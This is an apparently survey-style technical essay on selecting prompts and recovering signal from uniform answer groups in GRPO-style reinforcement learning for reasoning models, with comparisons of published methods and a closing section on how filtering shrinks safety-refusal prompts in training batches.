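A prompt's history can mislead because the model keeps changing. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) selects prompts by their history, then checks the selected prompts just before training. Most of the prompts that passed the first step but failed the second were relatively easy. This is to be expected as a model improves, since a prompt that recently produced both right and wrong answers may now produce only right ones.

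Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, model this change explicitly. Each prompt is in one of three states, depending on whether the model's answers would be all wrong, mixed or all right. The method keeps a probability for each state, $\mu_t$, and an estimate of how often prompts move between states, $\Phi_t$. Its prediction for the next step is

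$$\mu_{t+1} = \Phi_t\,\mu_t.$$

The method then selects the prompts most likely to produce a mix of good and bad answers, samples answers to them and updates both estimates with the results. It gradually gives less weight to old evidence about the transitions, so if a prompt hasn't been sampled recently, the predicted probability of each state drifts back towards one-third. The method tries these prompts again once clearly useful ones become scarce.

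Mao and colleagues compared this with three other ways of selecting prompts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics and averaged its accuracy over five tests:

| Selection | Accuracy | Answers generated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2% | – | – |
| Random | 48.6% | 737,000 | 27 hours |
| Excluding prompts once all answers are right | 49.2% | 737,000 | 28 hours |
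| Discarding uniform groups after sampling | 52.0% | 2,933,000 | 89 hours |
| Predicting mixed groups | 52.1% | 737,000 | 32 hours |

Prediction matched the accuracy of discarding groups after sampling, and it used only a quarter as many answers. The pattern was similar with a seven-billion-parameter model. In many of the tasks, about 90% of the selected prompts gave mixed groups, so prediction wasted few answers.

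A prediction can also come from a value model like PPO's, often called a critic. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, train such a critic and use its estimate for the bare prompt, converted to a success rate $p_c$. They combine it with $S$ past successes in $N$ attempts:

$$\hat p = \frac{S + n_c\,p_c}{N + n_c}, \qquad a = a_{\min} + (1-a_{\min})\,4\hat p(1-\hat p).$$

The constant $n_c$ sets how many attempts the critic's estimate counts for, so even a prompt the model has never tried has an estimated success rate. The trainer accepts a prompt with probability $a$. If the minimum $a_{\min}$ is 0.1, for instance, the trainer always accepts a prompt with an estimated success rate of 50% and accepts one at 99% about 14% of the time.

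In a 35-billion-parameter model trained on groups, this selection reduced the number of discarded answers and raised the average score from 79.0 to 80.5. The gain in a 1.5-billion-parameter model was only 0.2 points. Shen and colleagues compare the best checkpoints and do not systematically measure how much repeated runs vary, so the smaller gain means little. Their whole method takes 27% to 40% more time per update than their GRPO baseline because it also trains the critic. That would be a lot of extra time for prompt selection alone, but the critic also supplies a separate advantage for each token.

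### After sampling: DAPO's dynamic sampling

*Dynamic sampling*, which *DAPO* introduced, needs no prediction. It works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample a group of answers for each. The *DAPO* team used 512 prompts and 16 answers per prompt.
2. Score the answers and count the right ones in each group.
3. Discard every group in which none or all of the answers are right, and put the rest in a buffer.
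4. If the buffer holds fewer groups than a full training batch, draw more prompts and repeat.
5. Compute the advantages and update the model.

So every training batch contains the same number of mixed groups. Without this step, that number shrinks as the model masters more prompts, and the updates become noisier.

*DAPO* added its changes to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and raised the score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any single change, but the changes were added in only one order, and the gain might differ in another.

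If a fraction $u$ of groups is uniform, filling the batch takes on average

$$\frac{1}{1-u}$$

times as many groups as the batch holds, or 1.8 times as many at Big-Math's 44%. Sampling in whole batches adds to this. If a third of the groups in a batch of 512 are uniform, the trainer has to draw a second full batch and then has more mixed groups than it needs.

In practice, the factor can be large. Mao and colleagues' comparison implies a factor of four, which corresponds to at most 75% of groups being uniform. *Yuan3.0 Flash* gives the usual requirement as three times the training batch.

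The effect of filtering on training time is less clear. *DAPO* found that total time hardly changed. When all processors have to wait for the longest answer, the idle ones can generate additional shorter answers, and the model also needed fewer updates to reach the same accuracy. Mao and colleagues' run took more than three times as long as random selection. The two results are compatible if only the *DAPO* run had spare hardware capacity, so people training a model should measure the training time on their own system.

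### Stricter thresholds

A trainer can also discard mixed groups that seem too easy. *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) trains a model to prefer the best answers in a group to the rest, without computing advantages. It uses a prompt only if at most half of the answers to it share the group's highest reward, and permanently removes the prompt if more than 80% do. With groups of eight, it trains on prompts with one to four best answers, temporarily skips those with five or six, and removes those with seven or eight.

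They compared the 50% limit with a filter that discards only zero-variance groups, and averaged the scores on six mathematics tests:

| Training method | Zero-variance filter | At most half best answers |
|---|---|---|
| ReNCE | 58.9% | 63.0% |
| DAPO | 61.8% | 61.5% |

The stricter limit helped ReNCE, whose training otherwise became unstable after early gains, but it did not help DAPO. It therefore seems to address a weakness in ReNCE's objective. In GRPO and related methods, a group with seven right answers and one wrong one provides a useful signal about the mistake.

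Chen and colleagues filter by length after discarding uniform groups. They keep the 60% of remaining prompts whose average answer length is among the shortest 30% or between the 65th and 95th percentiles. This increased the work of generating answers by roughly 60%, close to the 67% that the formula gives. With training time fixed at 24 hours, the average score was 0.7 to 2.4 points higher with the length filter in all six comparisons. So prompts that pass a difficulty filter aren't all equally useful, although the experiments don't establish why length should identify the better ones.

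### The run that collapsed without filters

In *Logics-STEM*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the most dramatic evidence for filtering. They trained a science and mathematics model with a filter that dropped groups whose average score was below 0.1 or above 0.95. Without filters, accuracy and answer length collapsed early in the run.

But they had also switched off a second filter, which dropped answers that exceeded the maximum length. Without it, the software cuts such answers off, often before the final result, and the checker then marks them wrong. Xu and colleagues attribute the short answers to this. In *DAPO*, ignoring cut-off answers stabilized training and raised the AIME score from 30% to 36% before dynamic sampling was in use. The collapse in *Logics-STEM* therefore doesn't show that the difficulty filter was necessary.

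*Logics-STEM* explains its difficulty filter on the grounds that very easy and very hard groups have advantages near zero. Such groups waste computation, but they can't make a model collapse by themselves. An additional reward could cause the collapse, and *Logics-STEM* has one for length. However, it gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, so in all-wrong groups it should have lengthened the answers. The normalization could also be the cause. Xu and colleagues settled on REINFORCE++, which in its basic form subtracts the mean of the whole batch. Uniform groups then add noise, which a difficulty filter would remove. Two more runs, each with only one of the filters, would distinguish between these explanations.

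### Why the filter should read the verdict

*DAPO* filters prompts by the number of right answers. Later papers often describe its rule as discarding groups with zero reward variance, and Mao and colleagues write it as a condition on the standard deviation of the rewards. The two rules are equivalent when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, but *DAPO* also penalizes long answers, with a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480.

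Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are wrong and earn −1, and one of them gets a further penalty of 0.5 for running to 18,432 tokens. A filter on correctness discards this group, but a filter on total reward keeps it because the rewards differ. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the long answer an advantage of −2.65 and each of the seven shorter wrong answers +0.38. A filter on total reward therefore discards groups with identical rewards, which have no effect on the model anyway, and keeps those in which a side reward alone determines what the model learns.

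ReNCE's filter can also count wrong answers as good ones, because the reward gives partial credit for formatting. Zhang and Stratos give 1 for a right answer in the required box, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the box and 0 for anything else. If all eight answers are wrong and four are in the box, those four count as the best, the prompt passes the filter, and the model learns to use the box. If all eight answers are wrong and in the box, all eight tie for the highest reward. Under the rule as printed, the prompt then counts as mastered and never returns. Their text implies that overly hard prompts can come back later, so the software may handle this case differently.

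Dropping groups in which every attempt failed prevented the collapse of Wang's household agents. This is the best evidence for filtering by the pass/fail verdict instead of total reward. A filter on total reward would have kept those groups, because attempts within the same group earned different prediction rewards.

A verdict filter also limits where a developer's side rewards can act. Shen and colleagues trained their largest model with a length adjustment that favours shorter right answers in groups with high accuracy. Their filter discards groups in which all eight answers are right, so the model can learn brevity from this adjustment only in groups with at least one wrong answer.

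When a reward model scores the answers, the developer first has to choose a passing score, because filtering out only the prompts whose answers all get exactly the same score would remove almost nothing. If "I don't know" gets its own reward, the filter also needs a rule for prompts whose sampled answers are a mix of wrong answers and abstentions.

### What filtering does to the prompt mix

With 0/1 rewards, dynamic sampling mostly doesn't change what the model learns, even though it puts more prompts of medium difficulty into each batch. The discarded groups would have contributed zero to the update, so removing them leaves the relative influence of each prompt's rewards unchanged. For example, a prompt with a 5% success rate gets only a third of its groups into the batch, but the average update from those groups is three times the average over all its groups.

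The KL anchor and the entropy bonus act even on uniform groups. Once a trainer discards those groups, these terms apply only to the remaining prompts, so the anchor no longer pulls the model back on prompts it always answers correctly or always answers badly.

Other filters do change the influence of prompts. Removing a prompt before training sets its influence to zero, and ReNCE's 50% limit shifts training towards harder prompts. *Yuan3.0 Flash* shifts it towards easier ones. Its trainer discards uniform groups and fills the batch with extra copies of the mixed groups that have the highest success rates, instead of sampling new prompts. A small model's average time per training step fell from 928 to 437 seconds, and its accuracy kept improving. Both approaches worked in their own setting, so these results don't show whether harder or easier prompts should get more weight.

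### Biased estimates from the surviving groups

A group that survives the filter is not a typical sample of the model's answers. It contains at least one right answer, so in a group of eight the share of right answers is at least 12.5%, even if the true success rate is 5%. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, work out the consequences for mean-centred advantages with 0/1 rewards. They compare the advantage with its ideal value, the reward minus the true success rate. In surviving groups, advantages are on average too low on hard prompts ($p<0.5$) and too high on easy ones ($p>0.5$). For groups of eight, the averages are as follows, with the ideal values in brackets:

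| True success rate | Share right in surviving groups | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.9% | 0.831 (0.95) | −0.145 (−0.05) |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 0.441 (0.50) | −0.441 (−0.50) |
| 0.95 | 85.1% | 0.145 (0.05) | −0.831 (−0.95) |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that training gives too little credit to right answers on hard prompts and too small a penalty to wrong answers on easy ones. The table shows both effects, but nearly all of the shortfall comes from including an answer's own reward in the group's mean, which multiplies the credit or penalty by 7/8 with or without a filter. The filter mainly affects the common answers. On the 5% prompt, wrong answers get almost three times the ideal penalty, and on the 95% prompt, right answers get almost three times the ideal credit.

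One paper concludes that models learn too little from hard prompts and too much from easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias. The paper's remedy uses the training history to give hard prompts more weight, and it reports better results on five mathematics tests.

But the bias exists only among the surviving groups. Yang and colleagues state that the estimate is unbiased over all groups, and the discarded groups contribute nothing to the update. The average update for each prompt therefore still points towards a higher success rate, with the same relative weight as before filtering. Their remedy may help by giving hard prompts more weight, rather than by correcting the direction of training. Some results on dividing by the standard deviation also suggested that this extra weight is useful.

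The bias also distorts monitoring. If the training log counts only groups that survive the filter, a prompt with a 99% success rate appears to succeed 87% of the time, and a prompt at 1% appears to be at 13%. The log therefore barely shows real changes near 0% or 100%. Trainers should record success rates before filtering, when the data are already available.

### Prompts that never return

Dynamic sampling discards a group but leaves its prompt in the dataset, so training can still correct the model if it starts to fail on a prompt it had mastered. Permanently removing the prompt prevents this correction and keeps the failures out of the logs.

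Permanent removal also drops prompts that the model has not mastered. Under ReNCE's rule, a prompt with a true success rate of 70% has a 26% chance of at least seven right answers in a group of eight, so a few unlucky draws can remove it permanently. Mao and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the method that excluded prompts once all their answers were right to similar rigidity. They also note that this method keeps the all-wrong prompts, so its lower accuracy isn't due to permanent removal alone.

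The prediction methods avoid the problem in different ways. Shen and colleagues set a minimum acceptance probability, so every prompt can still be selected, and Mao and colleagues gradually discount old evidence. Zhang and Stratos describe GRESO as skipping prompts at random, whereas their own method removes them permanently.

A trainer who removes prompts can still test the model on a sample of them. The model should fail about one of 100 removed prompts, answering each once, if its success rate is still 99%, and about ten if the rate has fallen to 90%. Repeating this test every few hundred steps, separately for each category of prompt, would reveal forgetting and would take a tiny fraction of the compute needed to keep all the prompts in training.

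## Recovering a signal from uniform groups

Discarding a uniform group wastes answers that the model has already written and the checker has already scored. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found in *No Prompt Left Behind* that generating answers takes about half the time of a training step. Several methods train on uniform groups instead of discarding them. The checker's scores show whether the answers were good or bad, but the group contains nothing to compare them with, so the comparison has to come from a reference point outside the group, the model's own uncertainty, further samples or a worked solution.

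### A fixed baseline

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed 0.5 from every reward instead of the group's mean. Eight wrong answers then get an advantage of −0.5 each, and eight right ones get +0.5 each.

In the all-wrong group, the update makes the sampled answers less likely. Other answers must gain, because probabilities sum to one, but nothing directs the gain towards a right answer. Suppose a model can give three answers to a problem: X (wrong, 60%), Y (wrong, 39%) and Z (right, 1%). If it has one adjustable score per answer, which a softmax turns into probabilities, an all-wrong group changes the probabilities as follows, in percentage points for a step size of 1:

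| Sampled answers | X (wrong) | Y (wrong) | Z (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five X, three Y | −0.48 | +0.47 | +0.01 |
| Four X, four Y | +2.48 | −2.48 | −0.004 |

In the first case, 98% of the probability taken from X goes to Y. In the second, the most common wrong answer becomes more likely and the right one slightly less likely, although every answer in the group received the same penalty.

Over many groups, these errors average out. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that if each wrong answer gets an advantage of $-c$, all-wrong groups contribute on average

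$$c\,(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p$$

to the update, which raises the success rate $p$. But this is not information that GRPO had lost. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update, so with a baseline of 0.5 it is $\nabla p$, compared with $\frac{7}{8}\nabla p$ for mean-centred advantages in groups of eight. The fixed baseline spreads nearly the same signal over more groups and adds noise. For a prompt with a 1% success rate, the average squared advantage is 0.25 instead of 0.009, or 29 times as large.

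Penalizing a whole answer also penalizes its good parts. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had another language model judge each step in solutions to 500 mathematics problems, without seeing whether the final answer was right. It judged 51.5% of the steps in the wrong solutions to be correct. GRPO penalizes these steps, but in a mixed group the right answers can offset the penalty by reinforcing the same steps.

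Reinforcing every answer in an all-right group can narrow the range of answers the model gives. Suppose the model knows two valid methods for a problem and uses each half the time. If a group contains five solutions by the first method and three by the second, the update favours the first. The next group may reverse this, and on average neither method gains. But if one method becomes rare by chance, the model seldom samples it, so training seldom reinforces it, and it can disappear. GRPO reinforces neither method because every advantage in the group is zero.

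Nie and colleagues tested advantages of +1 and −1, which amount to a baseline of 0.5 with a doubled step. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and compared the result with a version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation:

| Training | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| Fixed baseline | 73.8% | 85.8% |

The untrained model scored 25.5%. In one GRPO run with groups of four, 69% of the groups were uniform, which helps explain why the model learned so little.

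The 45-point gap probably overstates the improvement in reasoning. When Nie and colleagues sampled answers of up to 512 tokens to 200 of the test questions, the untrained model was right 81.4% of the time, the GRPO model 85.3% and the fixed-baseline model 93.2%. The untrained model could already solve most of the problems. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens and required a particular marker before the result, so much of the gain may come from finishing in time and in the right format. Penalizing failures works well for these faults because the model can already produce a good answer instead.

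The benefit did not carry over to harder problems. On MATH-500, the models trained with groups of eight averaged 29.3% with the fixed baseline and 32.3% with GRPO. A two-billion-parameter model gained nothing even on GSM8K. Le and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B with advantages of +1 and −1 in uniform groups only. Its accuracy averaged 46.9% on three mathematics tests, compared with 46.8% for GRPO.

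Fixed penalties can also destabilize training. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined a method that gives every wrong answer −1 and every right one +0.1. One of the two runs shown in the paper collapsed, and the number of problems the model solved every time dropped sharply.

### A baseline from similar prompts

A baseline of 0.5 takes no account of difficulty. Failure on a problem that the model nearly always solves should count for more than failure on one that it never solves. *BV-Blend* estimates what to expect from past rewards on similar prompts. It sorts the prompts into clusters by meaning, keeps a running mean $\mu_h$ and variance $\sigma_h^2$ of the rewards in each cluster, and mixes them with the group's own:

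$$A_i = \frac{R_i - b}{s + \epsilon}, \qquad b = w\mu_h + (1-w)\mu, \qquad s^2 = w\sigma_h^2 + (1-w)\sigma^2.$$

The weight $w$ is higher when the cluster's past rewards are more numerous or vary less.

In a cluster with a past success rate of 30% and a weight of 0.5, each answer in a group of eight gets −0.46 if all are wrong and +1.08 if all are right. The reward for success is larger because success was less expected. If the past success rate were 70%, the values would be −1.08 and +0.46.

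With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *BV-Blend* averaged 51.7% on six mathematics scores, compared with 45.5% for GRPO. Fixing the weight at 0.5 gave an average of 43.7%, worse than using no history. The history is short because each new batch makes up 90% of a cluster's running mean. If the model has recently failed on every prompt in a cluster, the history has no variance either, and the method adds little.

### Imagined samples

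Nan and colleagues add one imagined right answer to every group when they compute the mean and standard deviation. The imagined answer has a reward but no text, so the model can't learn from it directly. In a group of eight wrong answers, the mean reward becomes 1/9 and each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.35. When every answer is right, the extra reward equals the others, so the advantages stay at zero.

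The imagined answer also changes the advantages in mixed groups. With one right answer in eight, the right answer's falls from 2.65 to 1.87, and each wrong answer's falls from −0.38 to −0.53. Because the advantages in a group now sum to less than zero, Nan and colleagues clip negative updates at 16% and positive ones at 24%.

Trained with this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 10.9% of the problems in the AIME 2025 competition per attempt, compared with 10.0% when trained with GRPO. Given 256 attempts per problem, it solved 60.0% at least once, compared with 53.3% for GRPO. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of two problems. On MATH-500, the gain per attempt was 0.6 percentage points.

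Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO; He et al.) extends the idea to both all-wrong and all-right groups. When the share of groups without signal exceeds a threshold, it adds imagined rewards to each of them, and it adds more as that share grows. If 55% of groups have no signal, each uniform group of eight answers gets six imagined rewards. These range from 0.017 to 0.1 in an all-wrong group and from 0.14 to 0.86 in an all-right group.

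The two ranges differ greatly in scale, but dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, as it does for side rewards. The real answers get −0.73 or +0.73. The imagined rewards therefore carry no information about the answers and only determine how much weight the verdict gets.

Zhang and colleagues use a gentler version for groups that remain uniform after extra sampling. They estimate the success rate as $(k+1)/(n+2)$ for $k$ right answers in $n$ attempts, which amounts to adding one imagined success and one imagined failure. For a group of eight, the methods compare as follows:

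| Reference point | Eight wrong | Eight right |
|---|---|---|
| Group's own mean (GRPO) | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed baseline of 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| *BV-Blend*, cluster at 30%, weight 0.5 | −0.46 | +1.08 |
| One imagined right answer, Nan and colleagues | −0.35 | 0 |
| Six imagined rewards, He and colleagues | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| One imagined success and failure, Zhang and colleagues, before any division | −0.1 | +0.1 |

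He and colleagues report average gains of 4 to 6 points over GRPO for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they also tested the method on each kind of group separately. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 58.6% with GRPO, 60.8% when they applied the method only to all-correct groups, 63.2% when they applied it only to all-wrong groups, and 67.2% when they applied it to both.

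With the seven-billion-parameter version, AVSPO reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 65.0% for GRPO and 68.3% for DAPO, which used 1.8 times as much sampling. However, training on 500 competition problems lowered this model's GSM8K score from 86.3% to 65.3% with GRPO and 69.7% with AVSPO. AVSPO's 4-point advantage there only means that the score fell less than it did with GRPO.

### The model's own uncertainty

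All of these baselines give every token in an answer the same advantage. Le and colleagues vary it by *token entropy*, the model's uncertainty when it chose the token, which tends to be high at the start of a new line of reasoning. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups unchanged. In a zero-variance group, token $t$ of answer $i$ gets

$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \alpha H_{i,t} & \text{if all answers are right,}\\[2pt] -\alpha\left(\max_k H_{i,k} - H_{i,t}\right) & \text{if all answers are wrong,}\end{cases}$$

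where $H_{i,t}$ is the token's entropy and $\alpha$ sets the strength, usually 0.1.

Suppose an answer has three tokens with entropies of 0, 1 and 2. If every answer to the prompt is right, the tokens get advantages of 0, +0.1 and +0.2, so training mainly reinforces the decisions rather than the routine text between them. If every answer is wrong, they get −0.2, −0.1 and 0. Training then discourages the tokens the model was more certain about but doesn't penalize the most uncertain one, which keeps alternative lines of reasoning open.

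The entropy doesn't show which token caused the mistake, though. A correct arithmetic step that the model predicted with certainty gets the largest penalty. A single very uncertain token also raises the maximum entropy, which increases the penalty on every other token in the answer.

Le and colleagues trained two models and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics tests:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
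|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Skipping prompts by prediction (GRESO) | 32.4% | 49.0% |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9% | 55.1% |

All rows have the same number of updates. To make that many, dynamic sampling had to generate 2.5 times as many answers as RL-ZVP with the smaller model and 5.3 times as many with the larger. Le and colleagues also report that RL-ZVP led by 19 points with the larger model when sampling was limited, but dynamic sampling made only 32 updates in that comparison, while RL-ZVP made 1,056.

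RL-ZVP's gain over GRPO depends on $\alpha$. With the smaller model, RL-ZVP averaged 49.9% on three of the tests at $\alpha = 0.1$, 46.8% at 0.05 and 45.8% at 0.3, while GRPO scored 46.8%. Leaving out either the all-wrong or the all-right groups lowered RL-ZVP's score by 2 to 3 points.

*Beyond Entropy* (2026) compares methods trained only on groups with zero advantages. RL-ZVP averaged 61.3%, about 3 points below the paper's own method, which weights tokens by an estimate of how likely each one is to be correct. This suggests that entropy is not the best guide to which tokens deserve credit, although the comparison comes from the paper that proposes the other method.

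A related method, in *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), penalizes a wrong answer more when the model is more confident in the answer as a whole. When every answer in a group is right, *EchoRL* uses entropy patterns in solutions from stronger models to select parts of the answers to learn from again.

### More attempts and rewritten prompts

A single right answer turns an all-wrong group into a mixed one, which gives the update a direction. The most direct way to get one is to keep sampling. Zhang and colleagues first sample eight answers to each prompt. If all eight are wrong, they sample two more at a time until one is right or the batch's budget runs out. Prompts that need no further attempts leave more of the budget for those that do.

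How much extra attempts help depends on the success rate. After eight failures, another eight attempts contain at least one success 34% of the time if the success rate is 5%, but only 8% of the time if it is 1%. In the experiments, the extra attempts increased the proportion of prompts with at least one right answer by 26%.

Zhang and colleagues then train on one right and one wrong answer from each rescued group. A success that took 16 attempts therefore counts as if the model solved the problem half the time, which gives hard problems more weight. They also drop many answers from other groups, so each prompt contributes 4.6 answers on average instead of 16. This reduced total computation by about 48% with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, while accuracy matched or slightly exceeded GRPO's. The reduction comes mostly from training on fewer answers, so it doesn't measure how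 much the recovered signal helps.

Groups in which every answer is right gain no contrast from this procedure, because it searches only for successes. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, could help with both kinds of group. A higher temperature can produce an unusual solution to a hard problem or a mistake on an easy one. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the temperature for each prompt according to that prompt's history and reports better accuracy on several mathematics tests.

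When success is too rare for more attempts to help, a better prompt may make it common. Adding worked examples did this for Hou's one-billion-parameter model. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *P²O*, automate the search for better instructions. Their method works in a cycle:

1. Sample six answers to each problem and mark the problem as hard if at most one is right.
2. Have a language model read the failures and propose new instructions, then test these on hard problems and keep a varied set of the best.
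3. In the next pass through the data, sample answers to the hard problems with these instructions added.
4. Train the model to give those answers to the original problem, without the instructions.

The last step matters because users won't supply the special instructions. When Lu and colleagues trained on the rewritten prompts instead, average accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, below GRPO's 60.5%. The step is also risky because some tokens in the answer may be very unlikely without the instructions, so the method ignores tokens whose probability differs too much between the two prompts. One run without this safeguard kept pace for most of training and then collapsed.

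Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of 5,000 mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over six tests:

| Training | DeepMath | DeepScaler |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 6 answers per problem | 54.8% | 60.5% |
| GRPO, 8 answers | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| GRPO, 12 answers | 54.7% | 57.0% |
| DAPO | 51.6% | 58.8% |
| P²O, with the model's own instructions | 63.0% | 64.7% |

P²O generates about as many answers in total, including those used to test instructions, as GRPO does with eight per problem. The gain on DeepMath is more convincing than the gain on DeepScaler, because GRPO's score on DeepScaler dropped by 4 points when it had more answers to learn from. The number of problems the model could not solve fell steadily during training. With Qwen3-8B, P²O scored 4.8 and 3.9 points higher than GRPO with six answers per problem.

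P²O offers nothing for all-right groups, since it rewrites only hard prompts.

### A worked reference answer

If the model can't find a right answer, the trainer can supply one. Nan and colleagues describe a method called LUFFY, which replaces one sampled answer with a stronger model's solution. In a group of seven wrong answers and one right reference, GRPO's formula gives the reference an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38 each, so the update reinforces the reference. If the sampled answers are all right, the reference is too, and all the advantages remain zero. For a harmful request, the reference would be a safe answer.

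The weakness is that the model might never have written such a solution itself. Learning it is closer to imitation than to reinforcing something the model can already do, and imitation can damage other abilities. *BV-Blend* compares several methods of this kind on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with averages for mathematics and for three tests of science and general knowledge:

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
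|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| Alternating between the two (ReLIFT) | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Reference answer in the group (LUFFY) | 50.1% | 57.8% |

Putting the reference in the group improved mathematics scores without harming the other subjects, while imitation before reinforcement learning lowered scores in those subjects by more than 12 points. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares ReLIFT with RL-ZVP in models of 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. At both sizes, ReLIFT did better on tasks with images but worse on text and video.

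Solutions close to the model's own style may be easier to learn from. Lu and colleagues also had a stronger model, Kimi-K2, write the instructions for P²O, and accuracy was 0.3 to 4.5 points lower than with the model's own instructions in all four settings with Qwen3-4B. Plain imitation of Kimi-K2's solutions, with the same budget, scored only 50.1% on DeepMath and 47.9% on DeepScaler.

### Choosing a remedy

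Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics problems with reliable checkers, and reliability matters more in uniform groups than elsewhere. Suppose a problem's answer key is wrong and all eight of the model's answers are correct. The checker marks them all wrong, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from them. A fixed baseline or an imagined success would train the model away from the correct answer each time. Similarly, if a reward model gives eight bad answers high scores, a positive advantage for the whole group reinforces whatever features earned those scores.

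These methods also need a trigger based on the verdict. RL-ZVP and AVSPO act when the rewards in a group have no variance, so a small length or format reward would switch them off in just the groups they are meant to repair.

When every answer in a group is wrong, it is usually better to obtain a right answer, because the model can then learn what to do as well as what to avoid. A trainer can estimate the success rate by sampling a few hundred answers to a selection of these prompts. If the rate is a few percent, extra attempts are enough. If it is near zero, better instructions, easier versions of the task or a reference answer are more promising. If none of these is available and the checker is reliable, it is worth testing a small negative advantage while monitoring the entropy and length of the answers. The test should include a run that drops the uniform groups but keeps the same overall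 update size, so that a gain from larger steps isn't mistaken for a recovered signal.

Groups in which every answer is correct need less intervention. Reinforcing them added 2 or 3 points in experiments by Le and colleagues and by He and colleagues. Both teams measured this separately only in models with fewer than two billion parameters, so the effect in larger models is unknown. It is safer by default to leave these groups' advantages at zero and keep their prompts in the training set, so that ordinary GRPO can correct any later failures.

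## Refusal: when every answer is unsafe or every one is safe

In safety training, a good answer usually refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one. *AlphaAlign* (2025) scores each answer 0 or 1 by comparing the prompt's label, harmful or harmless, with the output of a program that detects refusals. Other methods use a reward model that scores how safe an answer is. A model that has already had some safety training tends to respond to a given request the same way every time, so for many prompts the sampled answers are all good or all bad.

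### Whether training skips safety prompts

Suppose 20% of the prompts are harmful requests that the model refuses 99% of the time, and the rest are tasks that it solves half the time. With a 0/1 verdict and groups of eight, 7.7% of the groups for harmful requests are mixed, compared with 99.2% of the groups for tasks. Dynamic sampling keeps only mixed groups, so the safety share of the batch becomes

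$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.077}{0.2 \times 0.077 + 0.8 \times 0.992} \approx 0.019.$$

A batch of 512 groups would contain about 10 safety groups instead of 102.

Training therefore skips most safety prompts, mainly because their groups have zero advantages, not because of dynamic sampling. Without dynamic sampling, the batch would contain all 102 safety groups, but about 94 would have zero advantages, and the model would still learn about safety from the rewards in only 2% of the mixed groups. Dynamic sampling removes the effect of the KL anchor and the entropy bonus on the other 94.

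The share changes with the refusal rate:

| Refusal rate on harmful requests | Mixed groups | Safety share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.7% | 2% |
| 90% | 57% | 13% |
| 50% | 99% | 20% |
| 10% | 57% | 13% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

A safety share of 2% can be harmless or dangerous, and the composition of the batch looks the same in both cases. If the model refuses 99% of the time, it has little left to learn, and the share rises by itself if refusals weaken. But a model that refuses only 1% of the time gets almost none of the training it badly needs, and the share shrinks further as its behaviour gets worse.

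Training recipes commonly drop groups whose answers all receive the same reward, since they provide no signal. *Olmo 3* (2025), for instance, removes these groups and refills the batch. A stricter limit would do more damage to refusals. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open model, keeps only groups with a mean reward above 0 and at most 0.8 in its reasoning stage. Applied to refusals in groups of eight, that limit would discard a group with seven refusals and one unsafe answer, because its mean is 0.875. Training on such groups corrects occasional lapses, and without them the safety share in the example falls below 0.1%.

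In the closest experiment to this example, *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on arithmetic games, logic puzzles and pattern puzzles, not on safety. The pattern puzzles produced the most groups without signal, so they made up less of the filtered batch than intended. To correct this, the paper sampled each task more often in proportion to $1/(1-\rho)$, up to a limit, where $\rho$ is the share of the task's groups without signal. Combined with extra weight for weak tasks, this made the lowest accuracy among nine tasks 16 points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO.

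Restoring the 20% safety share in this way would take about 13 sampled groups for every mixed safety group, and 2.7 times as much sampling overall. For requests that the model already refuses 99% of the time, that is a lot of sampling for a small gain, and the extra weight on refusing could make the model refuse harmless requests too. For requests that it almost always answers, more sampling helps only if the model eventually produces a refusal. It sometimes does, and *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) raised refusals from 0% to 48% on prompts that produced mostly uniform groups.

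### Groups with only unsafe answers

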